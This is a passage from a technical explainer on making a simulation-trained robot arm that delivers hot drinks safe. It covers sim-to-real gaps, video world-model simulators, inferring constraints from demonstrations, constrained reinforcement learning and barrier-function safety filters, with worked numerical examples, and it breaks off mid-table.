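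Neither error would noticeably change the success rate. Someone reaches across the arm's path in only one delivery in 1,000, so even if all of those deliveries ended in a spill, the success rate would fall by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 95.0% to 94.9%. But the household would have about seven spills a year that never happened in the simulator.

Both examples are at the boundary between safe and unsafe. If hands were equally likely to appear anywhere in the metre ahead of the mug, the longer delay would raise the share of reaches that end in contact only from 24% to 27%. But a policy trained in the simulator to deliver drinks quickly isn't rewarded for leaving more room than it needs there, so many of its near misses may be within a centimetre or two of contact.

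### Fitting the simulator to the real arm

Engineers can adjust a simulator until it reproduces measurements from the real robot, a process called system identification. The team records a series of commands and the positions the real arm reached, then replays the same commands in simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues give a measure of the mismatch over T moments:

replay error = (1/T) Σₜ ‖simulated stateₜ − real stateₜ‖²

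The team then changes the simulated delay, friction and masses to make this error smaller.

The recordings have to include the movements that matter for safety. If the mug never slips in 200 gentle deliveries, the recordings show only that friction is high enough for gentle deliveries. The friction values of 0.37 and 0.40 in the example above would fit them equally well. To tell these values apart, the team has to fill the mug with cold water and lift it faster each time until it slips.

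Some errors persist at any parameter setting because the simulator leaves out part of the physics. Engineers can train a model to predict the difference between the simulator and the real robot, then add the predicted difference to the simulator's output. Researchers have done this for contact and friction, but the correction is likely to be poor for events that are rare in the real data, such as spills.

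The team should also check the simulator's criterion for success. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that some episodes meet this criterion in simulation but would fail in reality. It also notes that errors of any kind grow once the policy reacts to their results, so a simulator that matches reality when replaying recorded commands may still diverge from it when the policy chooses the commands.

### Randomising what the team can't pin down

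Even a simulator that closely matches reality becomes less accurate as conditions change, because gripper pads wear smooth and a wet mug is more slippery than a dry one. With domain randomisation, developers train a policy in many versions of the simulator, drawing friction, mass, delay and other settings from a range, so that the policy has to work across the whole range instead of for one best guess.

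The usual method averages results across the versions, which can hide a hazard. Suppose a policy never spills in four versions of the kitchen but spills in 20% of deliveries in a fifth, where the mug is slippery. The average is 4%, which is within a 5% limit. If the real kitchen resembles the fifth version, the arm will spill in about 20% of deliveries, four times the limit.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of failure on two real robots, a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met their safety limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the hardware.

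Their remedy makes the policy more cautious wherever the versions of the simulator disagree. At each moment in training, several versions predict what will happen next. The training program measures the spread of these predictions, v, and adds it to the safety cost c:

adjusted cost = c + λv

The constant λ sets the weight given to disagreement. Policies trained this way stayed within the limit on both robots, in five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. The Go1 walked about as well as before, and the car performed better because its more cautious policy no longer overshot the target.

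As and colleagues also proved that a large enough penalty guarantees safety on the real robot. But nobody can measure how large it has to be without real data, and disagreement between simulators is only a proxy for their error. If every version models the water as a solid block, their predictions will agree perfectly despite being wrong.

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) added random errors of a few per cent to a policy's observations and actions during training. On a real cart that balances a pole, the policy trained with this noise settled within two seconds, whereas one trained without it took at least 14 seconds. They also verified in simulation, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of scenarios would violate a constraint. That bound applies only to the starting states and disturbances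 they simulated. A 1% violation rate would also be too high for a robot delivering hot drinks, since at 20 deliveries a day it would mean an average of one violation every five days.

### Putting a bound on the gap

If the team knew how far the simulator could be wrong, it could keep the arm at least that much further from people. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, March 2026) gives such a bound, but for the difference between two models. One is a short set of equations for the TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, and the other is Gazebo, a detailed simulator with random variation built in.

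The equations predict the next state f(x, u) from the current state x (the robot's position and heading) and the command u (its forward and turning speeds). Gazebo gives a slightly different next state f̂ each time. The simulation-gap function γ is a bound on the difference between the equations and Gazebo's average:

| average of f̂(x, u) − f(x, u) | ≤ γ(x, u)

There is one such bound for each of the three numbers in the state. The researchers calculated them as follows:

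1. They chose starting states so close together that every possible state was within 0.017 of one of them.
2. From each starting state, they applied each of 441 commands for a hundredth of a second, once in the equations and 1,000 times in Gazebo, and averaged the Gazebo results.
3. They found the lowest function of a simple, pre-chosen form that lay above all the measured differences, plus a margin for errors in the averages.
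4. They added a further margin for the states between the samples.

The last step assumes Lipschitz continuity, meaning that moving the starting state by a distance r changes the outcome by at most L × r, for some constant L. Without this assumption, the gap could be small at every sampled state but very large at a state between two of them.

The confidence level comes from Chebyshev's inequality. If the variance of a single run is at most M, the chance that an average over N runs is off by more than δ is at most M/(δ²N). The researchers add these bounds for the three numbers in the state and get 4.05%, so they state the guarantee with 95.95% confidence.

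They then designed a controller that allows for the gap. An earlier controller used a bound that ignored randomness, taken from their *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024), and it hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 Gazebo runs from one starting point. The new controller hit none in 1,000 runs.

That is a clear improvement, but the 95.95% figure deserves some caution. With the published variance of 0.007, margin of 0.01 and 1,000 runs, the formula gives 7% for an error term that the paper lists as 0.28%. The proof also applies the inequality to one state and command at a time, so it doesn't show that the bound holds for all of them at once. And the bound on position is loose, at about 11 cm per step, while the robot can move only 1 cm per step.

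The kitchen team would have two bigger problems with the method. It compares equations with a simulator, Gazebo, so it bounds the gap to reality only if Gazebo is accurate, and the researchers leave measurements on real robots to future work. It also bounds only the average outcome, and the arm's average path could miss a hand by 5 cm even if one path in twenty hit it.

Contact breaks the smoothness assumption, or at least makes L so large that the bound is useless. In the friction example, a grip that can support 5.41 N holds the mug as the arm lifts it, but the mug slips if the grip can support only 5.39 N. The number of samples needed is also an obstacle. Collecting the data for a robot with three numbers in its state took 8.7 hours. An arm with seven joints has at least 14, a position and a speed for each joint, and just ten samples along each would make 10¹⁴ starting states.

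Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured the gap on physical robots, including a four-legged one, and found a bound on it that holds with at least a chosen probability. If each step of a movement has its own bound, the probabilities that a bound fails accumulate. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) explains that errors at different steps can be correlated in any way, so the simplest safe approach is to add these probabilities. A 0.1% chance of failure per step could reach 10% over 100 steps.

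Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, make the safety guarantee independent of the simulator. They first run a policy already known to be safe on the real system and record what happens. For each recorded action, they divide the probability that a new policy, trained in simulation, would have chosen it by the probability that the safe policy would, then multiply these ratios along each recording. The products serve as weights in an estimate of the new policy's safety cost, so recordings that resemble its behaviour count for more. The new policy takes over only if an upper bound on that cost is below the limit. If the simulator is poor, the test needs more real data, but the guarantee is no weaker.

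The kitchen team would first need a safe policy, and the new policy would have to stay close to it. If the ratio were 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the product would be nearly 14,000, and a few recordings would dominate the estimate. The team would also need thousands of recordings to capture a hazard that arises once in 1,000 deliveries.

### A navigation robot's collisions and its "safety rate"

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) shows why it matters what a safety figure measures. The researchers trained a policy to drive a simulated TurtleBot3 between eight cylinders, then ran it on a different robot, a Clearpath Jackal, in a laboratory with the same layout.

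| | Simulation | 500 real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collision rate | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| "Safety rate" | 99.1% | 99.2% |

He et al. take the steady safety rate as evidence that the policy kept its safety margins in the real world. But collisions became almost five times as frequent, rising to 40 in 500 trials (8.0%).

The two results are compatible because the safety rate is the share of moments, not trials, that pass a check. For each moment of a drive, a program works out the range of commands the policy might give if its sensor readings were slightly wrong. It then simulates the robot's movement until the next decision for each of nine commands from that range. The moment passes if none of the nine leads to a collision.

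Most moments in a drive that ends in a crash are safe, so 91.0% of the moments in the real collision trials passed, compared with 99.9% in the successful trials. Weighting these by 8% and 92% gives the published figure of 99.2%. Similarly, if the kitchen arm behaved safely for the first 99 seconds of a delivery and spilled the tea in the last second, the delivery would score 99%.

The kitchen team could learn little from the study, even on its better reading, that a policy trained in simulation still reached its goal 90% of the time on another robot. That robot drives on a flat floor and only has to avoid stationary obstacles, whereas a robot arm has to touch things to do its job, and the people around it move. The verification also used a very small network, with 26 units in each hidden layer, and still took 2.5 seconds for each moment it checked. A VLA has billions of parameters and works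 from camera images.

### Simulators that generate video

In a physics simulator, someone has to build every object and estimate its properties. A video world model instead learns from recordings to generate the camera images that would follow from a robot's movements. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) tests how well such a model works for judging policies.

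The simulator is a version of Veo 2, a text-to-video model, adapted using a large set of robot recordings. It starts from one real image from each of the robot's four cameras. The policy uses these images to select the robot's next movements, and the video model generates what the cameras would then show. This repeats with the new images for eight seconds, after which a person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

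To check the simulator, the team ran more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots, with five tasks and eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, and its success rates correlated with the real ones but were too low overall. For the best version, it also ranked four kinds of scene change by how much they hurt performance. Unfamiliar objects hurt it most. For example, when told to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush, the robot reached for a banana.

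The same method can produce hazards without endangering anyone. An image editor adds a knife or a person's hand to a photograph of the scene, and the policy acts in the generated video. In one scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a human hand as it reached for the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it. When the team recreated these scenes with props, the real robot did the same things.

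For the kitchen arm, this would be an easy way to find problems nobody had thought of. However, the 1,600 trials checked success rates. The paper gives examples of unsafe behaviour that also occurred in reality, but doesn't report how often the simulator predicted hazards that didn't happen or missed ones that did. Eight seconds is also shorter than most deliveries.

### Ranking policies and predicting hazard rates

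Success rates in later simulators correlate even more closely with real ones. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 across six policies, each with 90 matched sessions. According to the review *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), the video simulator RoboWorld reached 0.989 across eight policies.

Correlations like these can help a team choose between policies, but they don't establish a hazard rate. Suppose three policies spill in 1%, 2% and 4% of real deliveries, and in 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of simulated ones. The correlation is 1, and the team would rightly choose the first policy. But if it relied on the simulated rate, it would expect one spill per 1,000 deliveries, when the real rate is one per 100.

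Another common score, mean maximum rank violation, is even less suitable for rare events. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order, then averages these differences across policies. Zero is ideal, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports 0.002 for success rates. If two policies have real hazard rates of 0.1% and 0.5% and the simulator ranks them the wrong way round, the score is 0.004, which looks excellent even though the policy ranked as safer is five times as dangerous.

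The team can't apply a standard correction either, because some simulators underestimate success and others overestimate it. The Veo simulator underestimated it, whereas *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in its video simulator than on real robots.

### How generated video gets contact wrong

A video model has no built-in rule that an object stays where it is until something moves it. Veo sometimes made a new object appear while the gripper was handling a different one. *RoboWorld* (2026) shows objects falling apart or changing shape once the robot touches them. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) lists other faults, including objects that move when the gripper is near but not touching them, and objects that keep moving towards the goal after the gripper lets go.

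Some of these errors would hide the hazards the kitchen team is looking for. *ProWorld* (2026) describes "interaction hallucination", in which the robot misses its grasp but the video shows a successful lift. If the real gripper closes on the rim of a mug and knocks it over, but the video shows the mug being lifted, the team will miss the scald and record a success.

*DreamTrue* (2026) reduced this problem, mostly by no longer showing failed grasps as successful. Its average error in predicted success rates fell from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator rather than real robots. An error of seven points is small enough to separate a good policy from a poor one, but it is about 70 times the share of deliveries in which someone reaches across (0.1%).

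Automatic scoring adds its own errors. In RoboWorld, the VLM that scored the videos sometimes marked scenes as successful when almost nothing had changed. Video also doesn't record forces, so a gripper resting against a hand may look the same as one crushing it. *Physical Canvas* (2026) addresses part of this problem by predicting touch signals along with the images.

Google DeepMind removed unsafe content from Veo's training videos, which may leave the model with few examples of people getting hurt. *StressDream* (2026) steers video models towards plausible but serious outcomes, such as collisions, which helps to find hazards that random sampling would miss. The share of steered videos that end badly can't be used as a hazard rate, because the steering makes bad outcomes more common.

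### Measuring the gap on the kitchen arm

The team can use 20 of its 100 real trials to measure the gap in hazardous situations. In each trial, the arm carries cold water while someone slides a foam hand on a stick into its path. The team can follow the precautions of Chen and colleagues, who used harmless props and kept a supervisor beside an emergency stop. The team then recreates each trial in the simulator, with the hand in the same place at the same time.

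It should record distances and amounts as well as outcomes, since 20 trials are too few for counting rare events. The results might be:

| Invented result | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries completed | 19 | 19 |
| Average closest distance to the hand | 6 cm | 3 cm |
| Trials in which the mug touched the hand | 0 | 1 |
| Average water spilled | 0 g | 4 g |

The success rates match, but the real mug came 3 cm closer on average than the simulated one. This difference is stronger evidence of a gap than the single touch, which could be bad luck. At 0.6 m/s, an extra delay of 0.05 seconds would produce it. The team can measure the delay, correct it in the simulator and repeat the comparison with new trials. No simulator setting can reproduce the spilled water, because the simulator doesn't model liquid. For that hazard, the team could put a lid on the mug or limit how sharply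 the arm accelerates.

Some difference will remain after these corrections. Suppose in 20 new trials, the real mug never came more than 2 cm closer to the hand than the simulated one. The team could then treat every simulated delivery that passes within 2 cm of a person as a collision. If later reaches are like the ones in the trials, the chance that the next one has a larger error than all 20 is one in 21, or about 5%. The trials used a foam hand on a stick, so the team would have to measure the margin again for a person who sees the mug coming and tries to grab it.

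## Training a policy to respect constraints with few examples of violation

The kitchen team can use its corrected simulator to reproduce hazards that rarely appear in its 200 demonstrations. The next step is to train the policy to avoid them. Refusal demonstrations help with requests the arm should refuse, but many dangers arise during ordinary deliveries it should carry out. To address these dangers, the team could infer rules from what its operators avoided, train the policy on recorded failures, or let it practise in simulation with a limit on constraint violations.

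### Inferring a rule from a detour

Suppose an open laptop sits between the arm and a person who wants tea. The operators always carry the mug around the laptop, although the path over it is shorter. An observer would guess that they are protecting the laptop. Inverse constraint learning makes this kind of inference algorithmically, by searching for rules that would explain why demonstrators gave up a better path.

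Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that demonstrators prefer paths with a high reward but choose only among allowed ones. If C is the set of forbidden moves, the probability of a path ξ is:

P(ξ | C) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C) if ξ contains no forbidden move, and 0 otherwise

R(ξ) is the path's total reward. Dividing by Z(C), the sum of e^R over all allowed paths, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best allowed path is the most likely, but people sometimes take slightly worse ones. The method looks for the C that makes the demonstrations most probable. Forbidding a path that nobody took makes Z(C) smaller, so the paths people took become more probable.

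In the laptop example, the reward is −1 for every 10 cm the mug travels. The path over the laptop is 60 cm long, the one in front of it is 80 cm and the one behind it is 90 cm. All ten recorded deliveries took the path in front.

| Rule | Chance of going in front | Chance of doing so ten times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 1 in 2.7 billion |
| Never over the laptop | 73.1% | 4.4% |
| Never over or behind the laptop | 100% | 100% |

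Forbidding the path over the laptop makes the recordings more than 100 million times as likely. But the best fit comes from also forbidding the harmless path behind it. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) warn in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that data from a single task tends to produce rules like this, which forbid everything the expert didn't do. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), methods therefore usually look for the smallest set of rules that explains the data well.

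The method is also sensitive to mistakes. If an operator carries a mug over the laptop even once, the correct rule gives that recording a probability of zero, so the method rejects the rule.

### Forbidden or just inconvenient

The calculation assumed that the team knew the reward. Suppose no rule exists, but lifting a mug over the screen is awkward with the leader arm, and operators dislike it as much as an extra 80 cm of travel. The path over the laptop then has a reward of −14 instead of −6. The chance that all ten deliveries pass in front of the laptop is 4.3% without any rule, compared with 4.4% under a strict ban, so the team can't tell from the recordings whether operators were following a rule or avoiding an awkward lift.

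This kind of inconvenience is common in teleoperation. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes competent demonstrators whose controls force them into slow, segmented movements that the robot does not need.

The difference between learning a preference against carrying tea over a laptop and learning a ban on it matters when circumstances change. If chairs block both detours and the only other route around the laptop is 3 m long, an arm that had learned the preference would carry the tea over the laptop, while one that had learned the ban would take the long route or stop.

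The team also cannot simply learn the reward from the same recordings. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with two actions, one of which the demonstrator may take at most three-quarters of the time. A demonstrator who takes it exactly that often would behave the same way with any stronger preference for it, so their behaviour doesn't show how strong the preference is.

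More recordings of the same delivery would hardly help. The team needs situations in which operators who treat the rule as a ban would behave differently from those with only a dislike, such as the one with the chairs. Under the assumed rewards, an operator with only a dislike would choose the 3 m route about once in nine million deliveries, so a single recording of someone taking it would be almost enough to show that the rule is a ban. Operators could also carry a spoon past the laptop, or repeat the delivery with easier controls. If they take the spoon over the laptop but not the tea, the rule is probably about liquid.

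*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that observing the same preferences in two suitably different environments is typically enough to identify the reward up to a constant. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that uses uncertainty about the constraint to select informative new demonstrations.

Kim and colleagues use demonstrations of several tasks that share the same safety rules. If operators go behind a laptop while wiping a table, the shared rules can't forbid that path. But their proof that this method can recover the exact rule requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, which is 6,000 for a coarse grid of 1,000 positions and six directions. They regard exact recovery as the wrong goal for realistic problems, and aim instead for a policy at least as safe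 as the expert's.

The team could also ask the operators why they went around the laptop. That takes less effort than any of these methods, though it won't work for habits that people can't explain.

Recent methods can infer rules from video. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tracks points on objects and learns minimum distances and required orientations, which can differ between stages of a task. When the method infers a minimum distance, it uses the closest pass in the demonstrations. If the closest pass to a laptop was 30 cm, the arm would stay at least 30 cm away even if 15 cm were safe. The method also assumes that the demonstrators were close to optimal and that the rule can be expressed as a distance or an orientation, which excludes rules such as "Don't let go until the person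 has a firm grip".

No method can infer a rule from recordings in which the rule didn't affect anyone's behaviour. Nobody reaches across the arm's path in the original 200 demonstrations, so they contain no evidence of a rule about it.

### Learning from failures without copying them

In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use successes to teach the policy which actions to choose, and collisions only to estimate how good a situation is, so that the policy does not copy the failures in its data.

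The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a policy receives a numerical reward for its actions and training makes the more rewarding actions more likely. Here the policy learns only from existing recordings. A small wheeled robot gets a reward for reaching its goal, a smaller reward for progress towards it, and a penalty for a collision. One network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Another estimates V(s), roughly the total reward to expect from the recorded actions in that situation. Both networks learn from successful and failed drives.

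The policy then imitates the successful drives only, and gives each recorded action a weight of:

weight = e^(Q(s, a) − V(s))

An action whose expected reward is 0.5 above V gets a weight of 1.65, and one 1 below V gets 0.37. Suppose the robot squeezed past a table leg on a successful drive, but similar moves elsewhere ended in collisions. Those collisions lower the value of that move, so the policy imitates it less.

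The training data contained 200,000 samples, nine from successful drives for every one from a collision. The researchers compared four ways of training, averaged over three simulated rooms:

| Training | Collisions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning on successes | 13.11% | 82.22% |
| Weighted imitation, successes only | 12.33% | 83.27% |
| Weighted imitation, everything mixed together | 14.80% | 80.80% |
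| Failures for values, successes for actions | 10.89% | 85.33% |

Adding the failures without giving them a separate role made the robot collide more often than leaving them out. This is probably because the weight in the formula never reaches zero, so a policy trained on the mixture still imitates the actions that led to collisions, though less strongly.

The improvement over behaviour cloning is modest. In 450 drives (50 tasks in each of three rooms, over three trials), the separated method had 49 collisions and behaviour cloning had 59. The difference could be chance, although the separated method did better in all three rooms. In the hardest room it still collided in a quarter of drives. On two real robots, it completed courses on which the other versions collided or got stuck.

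The method has a more basic limitation for the kitchen arm. Failures can change how strongly the policy imitates each successful action, but they can't add an action that is missing from every success. If no successful delivery shows the arm stopping for a hand, no number of simulated scalds will provide an example of how to stop. That example would have to come from the staged reaches in the audit.

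Failures can also be used to train a separate predictor. *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) trained one network in simulation for each type of failure, such as excessive force, collision or a lost grip. A real robot then practised a task it had seen a person do on video. The networks scored possible movements close to the person's, and the robot tried those with the lowest predicted risk. If none looked safe, it went back a step and tried something else. This let the robot practise without experiencing the failures itself, provided the simulated failures resembled real ones.

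### Practising with a limit on violations

In constrained reinforcement learning, the policy tries its own actions, usually in simulation, and receives a cost for violations as well as a reward for the task. The objective is:

maximise J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

J_R is the average total reward of policy π over many rollouts, J_C is its average total cost, and b is the cost limit. (Both totals usually count later steps slightly less.) Most methods turn the limit into a price λ for each unit of cost, called a Lagrange multiplier. They alternate between improving the policy on reward minus λ times cost, and adjusting the price:

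new λ = old λ + α (J_C − b), but never below zero

The price goes up while the policy exceeds the limit and down when it is below it, and α sets how fast.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference, started with λ = 0.001 and α = 0.035. For a task in which the robot had to find an object, the limit was 20% of 11.6, the average cost after ordinary reinforcement learning, or about 2.32. If the policy averages a cost of 10 in a round of practice, the new price is:

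0.001 + 0.035 × (10 − 2.32) ≈ 0.27

Suppose a shortcut earns 0.1 extra reward but causes half a violation on average. Its net gain was 0.0995 under the old penalty per violation, but under the new one it loses 0.035, so training makes the policy less likely to take it.

A fixed penalty could also discourage the shortcut, but somebody would have to guess its size. In SafeVLA's comparison, no fixed penalty that met the cost limit achieved as high a success rate as the adjustable one.

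### How SafeVLA produced and reduced violations

SafeVLA trained a policy for a simulated mobile robot with an arm, which had already learned by imitation. Its three tasks were finding an object, picking one up, and fetching one from elsewhere in a house. To make unsafe behaviour appear, Zhang and colleagues drew on 150,000 generated indoor scenes and 800,000 object models, and looked for five hazards:

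- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight corner
- hitting something the robot had seen earlier but could no longer see
- disturbing fragile objects near the one it was handling
- knocking down something precarious, such as a knife at a table's edge
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

A program detected each hazard. To find precarious objects, for example, it gave every object a tiny push and recorded which ones moved. Every violation had a cost of 1, whatever its severity, and the cost of a violation that developed over several steps was assigned to the last step.

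This table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe, which fine-tuned the same starting policy using ordinary reinforcement learning:

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.36 | 1.85 |
| Pick one up | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.08 | 0.37 |
| Fetch one | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.36 | 8.08 |

The total cost across the three tasks fell by 84%, and success rose slightly in each. (The paper also gives the fetching cost as 8.98.) This is strong evidence that constrained training can remove most violations of a kind that the simulator can produce and detect.

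The hazards in the training scenes were essential. Training with the same algorithm and the same kind of limit in simplified one-room scenes without hazards gave the policy too few violations to learn from. Its average cost on the finding task was 5.01 instead of 1.85, and its success rate fell to 64.5%.

Even the full version of SafeVLA often violated constraints. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) tested it with a stricter definition of success that allows no violations, and it succeeded in 59% of navigation episodes and 34% of fetching episodes. For a task such as bringing someone hot tea, these figures are more relevant than success rates that allow violations.

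### When the conditions change

Zhang and colleagues also changed colours, lighting and materials in the test scenes. On the finding task, all three changes together raised the cost from 1.85 to 3.21, still far below FLaRe's cost in normal conditions. Picking up an object was more sensitive to colour changes, which raised its cost from 0.37 to 1.82. Success rates changed by only a few points.

Garbled instructions reduced success on the finding task to 29.6%, but the safety cost rose only to 2.55. This is the right way for a robot to fail when it doesn't understand a request. In another test, which made every task practically impossible, FLaRe's policy kept colliding with things and averaged a cost of 71.7, compared with 2.2 for SafeVLA.

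The test on new kinds of hazard is less convincing. GPT-4 proposed five additional checks for hazards such as hitting a wall or getting stuck in a doorway, and SafeVLA's cost on them was 0.53, against 11.14 for FLaRe. But the original checks already caught at least 95% of the violations each new check flagged, so the policy had already trained against nearly all of them.

The researchers also ran a trained policy on a real two-armed robot, which avoided obstacles while picking up an object. They didn't measure a violation rate in this demonstration.

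### Why an average limit lets severe accidents through

Because SafeVLA counts all violations equally, a drop in common, minor ones can hide a rise in serious ones. In a breakdown by hazard, the average cost of tight corners fell from 7.79 under FLaRe to 0.54 under SafeVLA, but the cost of touching dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065. The equipment figures are small and the rise may be chance, but the total cost would look excellent even if the rise were real.

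Weighting costs by severity would help, but the average can still hide rare accidents. Suppose a few drops of cold water on the table cost 0.1 and a serious scald costs 100. A policy that drips on every delivery then has the same average cost as one that delivers perfectly except for one scald in 1,000 deliveries.

| Policy | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Drips every time | 0.1 | 0.1 |
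| Scalds once in 1,000 deliveries | 0.1 | 10 |

Both policies meet a limit of 0.1 on the average, and the multiplier has the same effect on both. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the general point that a limit on average cost doesn't control how often a rollout exceeds the limit.

The last column is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) defines it as the expected cost of the worst ε share of outcomes, and limits that instead of the overall average:

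CVaR_ε(cost) ≤ β

With ε = 1% and β = 0.1, the scalding policy exceeds the limit by a factor of 100. The smaller ε is, the more the limit depends on the worst accidents. *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that lowering ε reduced the share of simulated rollouts that exceeded the cost limit.

However, enforcing a limit on the tail requires examples from the tail. If a scald happens once in 1,000 deliveries, a batch of 1,000 simulated deliveries has a 37% chance of containing none, and the estimated CVaR is then zero. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the mean and variance of all rollouts to bound the chance of a high cost, so it doesn't rely on the few worst ones. That estimate is stable when costs are frequent, but scalds are rare. The kitchen team would do better to have someone reach across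 in, say, half of the simulated deliveries. The resulting CVaR would describe that artificial mixture instead of a real household, but the policy would at least train on these encounters regularly.

For most of training, ShieldVLA replaces the limit on total cost with a network that estimates whether the robot can still avoid a violation from its current situation. The estimate is based on the worst moment ahead instead of the sum of all costs. The policy trains only on the task when the network estimates that a violation is avoidable, and otherwise only on getting back to safety. Tayal and Nambi report violation-free success of 68% in navigation and 49% in fetching, compared with SafeVLA's 59% and 34%, though about half of the fetching episodes still failed or included a violation. They tested only in simulation, and they note that the method needs enough practice close to the boundary of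 safety, which is hard to get when unsafe events are very rare.

### Choosing for the kitchen arm

| Method | What the arm would need | How it would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring constraints | Demonstrations in which a rule and a preference lead to different paths | It bans a harmless path, or treats a ban as a mild dislike |
| Learning from failures | Many labelled failures, plus successes that show a safe alternative | It gives dangerous moves a low value but has no better action to imitate |
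| Constrained reinforcement learning | A simulator that produces the hazards, a program that detects them, and millions of practice steps | It ignores harms the simulator lacks, or allows rare severe ones |

Inference suits rules about objects that don't move, such as the laptop, and the team can show operators the inferred rule before using it. Failure data makes more sense for spills and lost grips, which the team can produce with cold water.

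For handling people who reach across the arm's path, constrained training in simulation is the best of the three, because it lets the arm discover responses that nobody demonstrated. Practising on the real arm isn't an option. SafeVLA took 15 million steps for its simpler tasks, which at five actions a second would be about 35 days of continuous practice, with a person in the way for much of it. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA inside a video world model that also predicts safety costs. This would avoid building every scene by hand, but the policy could learn from the video model's errors in predicting contact.

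The team could start from the cloned policy and set a penalty of 1 for a bump, 10 for touching a person with the mug and 100 for getting hot water on skin. Any simulated pass within 2 cm of a person would count as a touch, to allow for the gap the team measured on the real arm. Since the simulator treats water as solid and can't model spills, the team would also have to penalise sharp acceleration and tilting as proxies for them.

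Like the staged demonstrations, so many reaches could teach the arm to stop when it doesn't need to. The team should therefore test it separately on ordinary deliveries and on deliveries with a reach.

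## Limiting the robot's actions while it runs

Constrained training makes violations rarer, but the trained network can still output a dangerous movement, and nobody can check how a network with billions of parameters will respond to every camera image the arm might receive. A safety filter is a component between the policy and the motors that changes or blocks any action it predicts will lead to a violation. It can be far simpler than the policy, and therefore easier to verify. If an engineer can prove that the filter never lets the mug approach a person too fast, that guarantee holds whatever action the policy outputs, and the team can retrain the policy without redoing the proof.

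The proof covers only what the filter has information about. The filter in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) needs the robot's joints and outline, its speed and braking limits, its stopping distance, and a map of free space that errs towards marking space as occupied. An unexpected load or a blind spot in the sensors voids the guarantee. For the kitchen arm, the outline has to include the mug, and the braking limit has to be the hardest the arm can brake without spilling the water, which is well below what the motors can do.

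### A speed limit that depends on distance

Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary of safety. Suppose the mug must stay at least 0.2 m from a person. If d is the current distance, then:

h = d − 0.2

Since the arm has to start braking before it reaches the boundary, the filter limits how quickly h may fall, and the limit gets stricter as h gets smaller:

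rate of change of h ≥ −γh

The gain γ sets how late the arm may leave its slowing down. If the person stands still and the arm approaches at speed v, then h falls at the rate v, and the condition becomes:

v ≤ γ(d − 0.2)

With a gain of 2 per second and a distance of 0.5 m, the arm may approach at up to 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m/s. If the policy commands 0.4 m/s, the filter leaves the action unchanged, but if it commands 0.9 m/s, the filter reduces the speed to 0.6 m/s.

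An arm that always moves at the limit gets closer without ever reaching the boundary, because h shrinks in proportion to itself:

h(t) = 0.3 × e^(−2t)

The mug is 24 cm from the person after one second and 20.5 cm after two. An arm that starts in the safe set and obeys the condition stays in the set, a property called forward invariance.

The gain also determines how hard the arm has to brake. Along this path the deceleration is γv, which starts at 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 m/s², the hardest braking the full mug could take without sloshing in the earlier example. With a gain of 10 per second, the mug could continue at 0.6 m/s until it was 6 cm from the boundary, but the arm would then have to brake at 6 m/s², and the water would probably spill.

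### When the measured distance is wrong

The filter uses the distance the camera reports. Suppose the camera overestimates it by 0.1 m:

| True distance | Measured distance | Speed the filter allows | Correct limit |
|---|---|---|---|
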